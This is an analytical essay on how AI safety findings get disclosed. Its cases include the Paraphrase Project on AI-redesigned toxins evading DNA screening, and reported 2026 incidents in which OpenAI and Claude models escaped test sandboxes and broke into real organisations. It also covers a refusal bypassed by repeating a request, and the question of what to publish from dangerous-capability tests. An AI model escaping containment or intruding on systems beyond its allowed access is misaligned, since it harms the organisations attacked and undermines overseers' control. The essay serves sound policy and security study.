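The best example of coordinated disclosure for an AI-related safeguard comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to worry in autumn 2023 that open-source AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software no longer recognised them.

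*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2 October 2025) reports that thousands of AI-redesigned protein variants passed DNA screening software. Up to 100% of the variants of one toxin, ricin, escaped detection, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*. The team worked with the makers of the software, who released improved versions before the paper was published.

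Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap as patches lift detection to 97%* reports that the work with the software makers took ten months and that three of the four deployed the update, though Particle News is a news aggregator and not a strong source. The improved tools still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to keep their function. Nobody had made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is uncertain whether they would have worked.

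The team then published the finding but restricted the sensitive data and code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists who want access apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state who they are and why they want the material. A committee of experts reviews each request, and the material is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is. In Swire's terms, this is information sharing, since the details could help both defenders and attackers.

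Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes the project as following the familiar model from cybersecurity. That seems fair, but the conditions were unusually good. There were only four software makers to tell, and the DNA companies had no reason to prefer the old software, unlike someone with a jailbroken open-weight model. The ten-month embargo was also much longer than most software vendors get. If the repair needed all that time, Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have expired about seven months before it was finished.

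The case suggests that a long embargo can hold when few people are involved, and that researchers can warn the public about a weakness without releasing everything needed to use it. It can't show that either precaution prevented attacks, because nobody knows whether an attacker had the same idea in 2023 or would have had it after an earlier announcement. There is also no similar weakness that other researchers published immediately to compare it with. The software makers might have worked faster under public pressure.

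It is also hard to tell how much the restrictions on the data achieve. Horvitz originally worried about tools that anyone could download, so a skilled group might be able to repeat the work without applying to the committee. The restrictions protect most against attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could use the results but couldn't have produced them. The project team didn't try to count these attackers.

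### The disclosures of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a containment failure during a test, not a jailbreak by an outside user, but it shows how a public account of one developer's failure can affect another developer.

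Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. Its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It halted its cyber tests on the first day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published the account on 30 July.

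The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. The incidents involved only six of the runs, and someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Knowing what to look for probably helped a great deal.

The cause also differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. A description of OpenAI's exact flaw would not have revealed this mistake. The useful information was that a supposedly sealed test could reach real systems, which was of very little help to attackers. A jailbreak is a much harder case, because the details that help the developer fix it are often the same ones an attacker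 needs.

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review, which is better evidence of a link than the dates alone. Anthropic might have found the incidents later anyway. It also had reasons to present its conduct well, and it stresses in its account that it found the problem itself and that the models had not deliberately tried to escape. It planned to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine all the transcripts, but at first it released only a general account, partly to protect the affected organisations.

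OpenAI might have got the same response by warning other developers privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. But a private warning may not have reached testing companies like Irregular, or developers outside the forum. It would also have put less pressure on Anthropic to publish what it found.

News coverage could easily exaggerate how often disclosure works this way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, could report on Anthropic because the company had searched its records, found incidents and disclosed them. A developer that ignored OpenAI's account, or that found an incident and kept quiet, would not have made the news. To learn how common Anthropic's response was, someone would have to ask every developer whether it searched its test records after 21 July and what it found.

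## Should the results of dangerous-capability tests be published in full?

A jailbreak report gives the developer something to block, but a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, may not. A model with enough knowledge of virology to help someone make a dangerous virus isn't malfunctioning, and the same knowledge is useful to people who develop vaccines. The developer can filter requests, restrict who uses the model and protect its parameters from theft, but usually can't remove the dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge too.

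Other people may be able to do more, and they don't have to wait for a patch. A government can tighten controls on laboratory supplies, another developer can run the same test on its own model, and a company that makes DNA to order can improve its screening. The main question for capability results is therefore how much detail these people need and what attackers could do with it.

### Four levels of detail

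In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, and sometimes just from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent option, even if it has already been published.

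The table applies these types to four things a developer could publish about a test.

| What the developer publishes | Main hazard | Who gains | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | Attention | Governments and other developers, who can follow how fast abilities grow | Which model to try |
| A statement of which tasks the model helps with | Attention, sometimes an idea | Possible targets, who can see which defences to strengthen | Which parts of an attack to give to the model |
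| The test questions | Idea | Other testers, who can repeat the test | Which steps experts consider important |
| Transcripts of successful help | Data | The few people who check the result | The help itself |

Publishing a score is fairly safe, since developers advertise their models' abilities anyway. Publishing transcripts is hard to justify in a field like biology, because an attacker who has the transcript no longer needs the model, and hospitals can prepare for an outbreak without reading it.

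Test questions are useful to other developers, but one reason to withhold even harmless ones is that published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

The statement of tasks is the hardest to judge. Suppose an attacker is choosing among 50 approaches, two of which would work. If he tries them in random order, he needs 17 attempts on average to find one. If a report narrows the choice to ten approaches that include both, he needs about four. Bostrom saw the same problem in defence planning, where the better people identify their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. But a narrower list also saves effort for defenders, whose time is limited too. Whether publishing it does more good than harm depends on which side can act on it sooner.

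### What Anthropic and the UK published in 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on abilities and risks, with each major model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
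- CB-2 means that a model can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.

The card contains many scores, and one shows why a score needs an explanation. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 of an earlier model. Someone who saw only these numbers might think the new model was safer. Anthropic did not consider the difference meaningful, and explained that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.56, compared with 0.221 for experts.

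Anthropic described the model's strengths and weaknesses only in broad terms. In one trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. The card reports that all five chose the same main class of agent and that every plan had critical gaps, but it doesn't name the class or describe the plans.

Anthropic could give more detail about a second exercise because its purpose was protective. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three pairs that had one. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

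Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might reach CB-2. Six pairs are too few to show that the model makes up for missing expertise. Still, testing a dangerous skill on a harmless problem is a good way to make results easier to publish, but outsiders then have to judge whether the skill carries over to weapons.

Secrecy about a software flaw can end once there is a patch. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model Anthropic gave to the partners in Project Glasswing had written working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while the model's predecessor had done so twice in several hundred attempts. They explained some patched flaws in full, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, but withheld the details of the unpatched flaws, which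 were more than 99% of those they had found.

For some of the unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. Anyone with the document can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the document. They promised that Anthropic would publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Readers can then confirm that the document existed in April and has not changed since. Until then, they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real.

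A developer could also use hashes for biology tests. It could publish a hash of its questions and transcripts with the system card and later show the documents to a government tester, who could use the hash to check that nobody had altered them. If a document is short enough to guess, the developer has to add random text before hashing it, or someone could try every possibility until the hash matched.

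Carlini and colleagues openly described their method, which used a simple request to find a vulnerability and a way of ranking a program's files so that the model starts with the most promising ones. The description is an idea hazard because readers can try the method with other models. The danger from Mythos Preview itself was lower because few people could use it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model generally until it had better safeguards, and that OpenAI planned to limit a similar model to a small set of companies.

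The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results for models from several developers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave average scores, spending limits and costs, but not the tasks or transcripts. It also revealed that one model sometimes refused a task and that repeating the request got past the refusal. Withholding this would have protected hardly anyone, because the model was open-weight.

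| | Anthropic on chemistry and biology | Anthropic on software flaws | AISI on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks the model helps with | In broad terms | In detail | By skill and difficulty |
| Test questions | Described, not reproduced | The method and the gist of the request | Described, not reproduced |
| Successful help | No harmful plans | Details of patched flaws only | Number of steps completed |

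### When secrecy hides weak testing

A developer has reasons to overstate or understate its test results, because a high score suggests a capable product and a low one may help the developer avoid restrictions. Readers who see only a conclusion can't tell how well the evidence supports it.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

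Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this range is too wide to establish a very low risk.

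Five of the 16 participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field.

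METR could examine the questionnaire because Anthropic had shared it privately. Publishing it would have given attackers nothing useful. The same is true of much of the information people need to judge a test, such as how many experts took part, how long they had and how much computing power the model could use.

When a developer publishes this information, outsiders can find problems without METR's access. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Claude Mythos 5.1, examined a test of designing RNA sequences. The model could use up to one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), worth about $50, while human participants had up to three hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars at the wages Anthropic pays such specialists. The post concluded that the model might do better with more tokens. It also objected that only three experts had given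 feedback on chemical weapons, though it agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2.

Some facts can be dangerous to publish now but useful to publish later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon filters had not covered its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Announcing the gap during those eleven months could have led an attacker to seek work on the platforms to get around the filters. Disclosing it afterwards alerted governments and other developers to a mistake they could look for elsewhere, and that outsiders would probably never have discovered themselves.

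Bostrom warned that an enemy who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets tend to overrate the danger of publication because their access gives them power. Both points are reasons to let someone outside the company check what it removes, though neither makes a transcript about weapons safe to publish.

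### Redactions and who checks them

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system card can meet this duty, and that developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists nearly the same grounds for redacting the separate document in which a developer explains how it manages risk. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

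A summary doesn't have to include test questions or transcripts, so the law fits the practice in Anthropic's system cards. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state government instead. The state can pass these reports to legislators and federal officials, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the public can't obtain them through a records request. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature explains that such reporting lets the government respond if a model develops abilities that threaten the public.

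The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, separates the two audiences more clearly. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full report on a model. They publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would similarly have let the state's attorney general see a developer's safety plan with almost nothing removed, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

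A developer's reasons for redaction can be broader than California's. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which predates SB 53, that it had removed proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. ZwillGen does not list unfinished analysis among California's grounds for redaction, and removing such analysis could easily hide weak testing.

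The most detailed outside check on redactions is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns harmful actions a model might take on its own. Anthropic had removed five passages from the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read the full version and considered each redaction's scope, the reason given for it, whether it balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

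This is good evidence about those five passages, but it doesn't cover weapons. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February risk report either. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review of automated research. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR wants to remove it from future agreements.

Outsiders take part in Anthropic's biology tests, such as the panel from the consultancy Deloitte that tested Mythos 5. But supplying evidence is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the company's conclusion. The LessWrong post found no published outside assessment of that kind for Mythos 5.1. It suggested modelling one on a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about an earlier Anthropic risk report. SecureBio has the right expertise, but it helped to create several of the tests Anthropic uses,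 so somebody else should probably check those.

### How long withholding can matter

Withholding the details of what a model can do protects people less once attackers can download a model with the same ability. AISI's July comparison gives a rough idea of how soon that happens in cybersecurity.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also had each model make ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

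AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A month earlier, an AISI official had put the gap at 5 to 7 months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it considers the attacks weaker evidence. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

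If that gap holds, withholding a transcript of a cyberattack protects people for roughly 4 to 7 months after the closed model comes out. After that, an attacker can produce a similar transcript with an open-weight model. For Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, that protection would have ended between early August and early November. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

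Secrecy about the hardest tasks may be useful for longer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks the best models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model 4 months behind the best can reliably complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model 7 months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long.

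Defenders need those months too. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. Kenna Security's figures suggest that patching alone could take most of that time, and a developer that delayed even a general warning by three months would use up 43% to 75% of it. The short gap is therefore a good reason to publish scores and broad warnings early, even if the developer withholds transcripts until attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

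These figures apply only to cybersecurity, and AISI cautions against extending them to other abilities. Defences against biological attacks may also take longer to improve. The repair in the Paraphrase Project, for example, took longer than the gap AISI measured.

### Measuring the effect of publication

None of these documents measures whether publishing capability results changed what attackers or defenders did. The studies of software flaws are a poor substitute, because much of the benefit they looked for came from patches.

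As with jailbreaks, the developer of a hosted model could check its stored requests for signs that publication drew attackers' attention. Suppose its system card names three areas of biology in which the model is helpful and leaves out three similar ones. The developer could count suspicious requests in all six areas before and after publication. If requests doubled in the named areas and stayed level in the others, the card probably drew attackers to the named areas, though some of the increase might come from journalists and researchers checking the claim.

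The benefits would be easier to study, because someone could ask governments, other developers and DNA companies what they did after reading a result and which missing details would have changed their response. If most of them needed only the score and a general description, the developer would have little reason to publish more. If they needed specifics, the developer could send those privately and check a year later whether anyone had used them.
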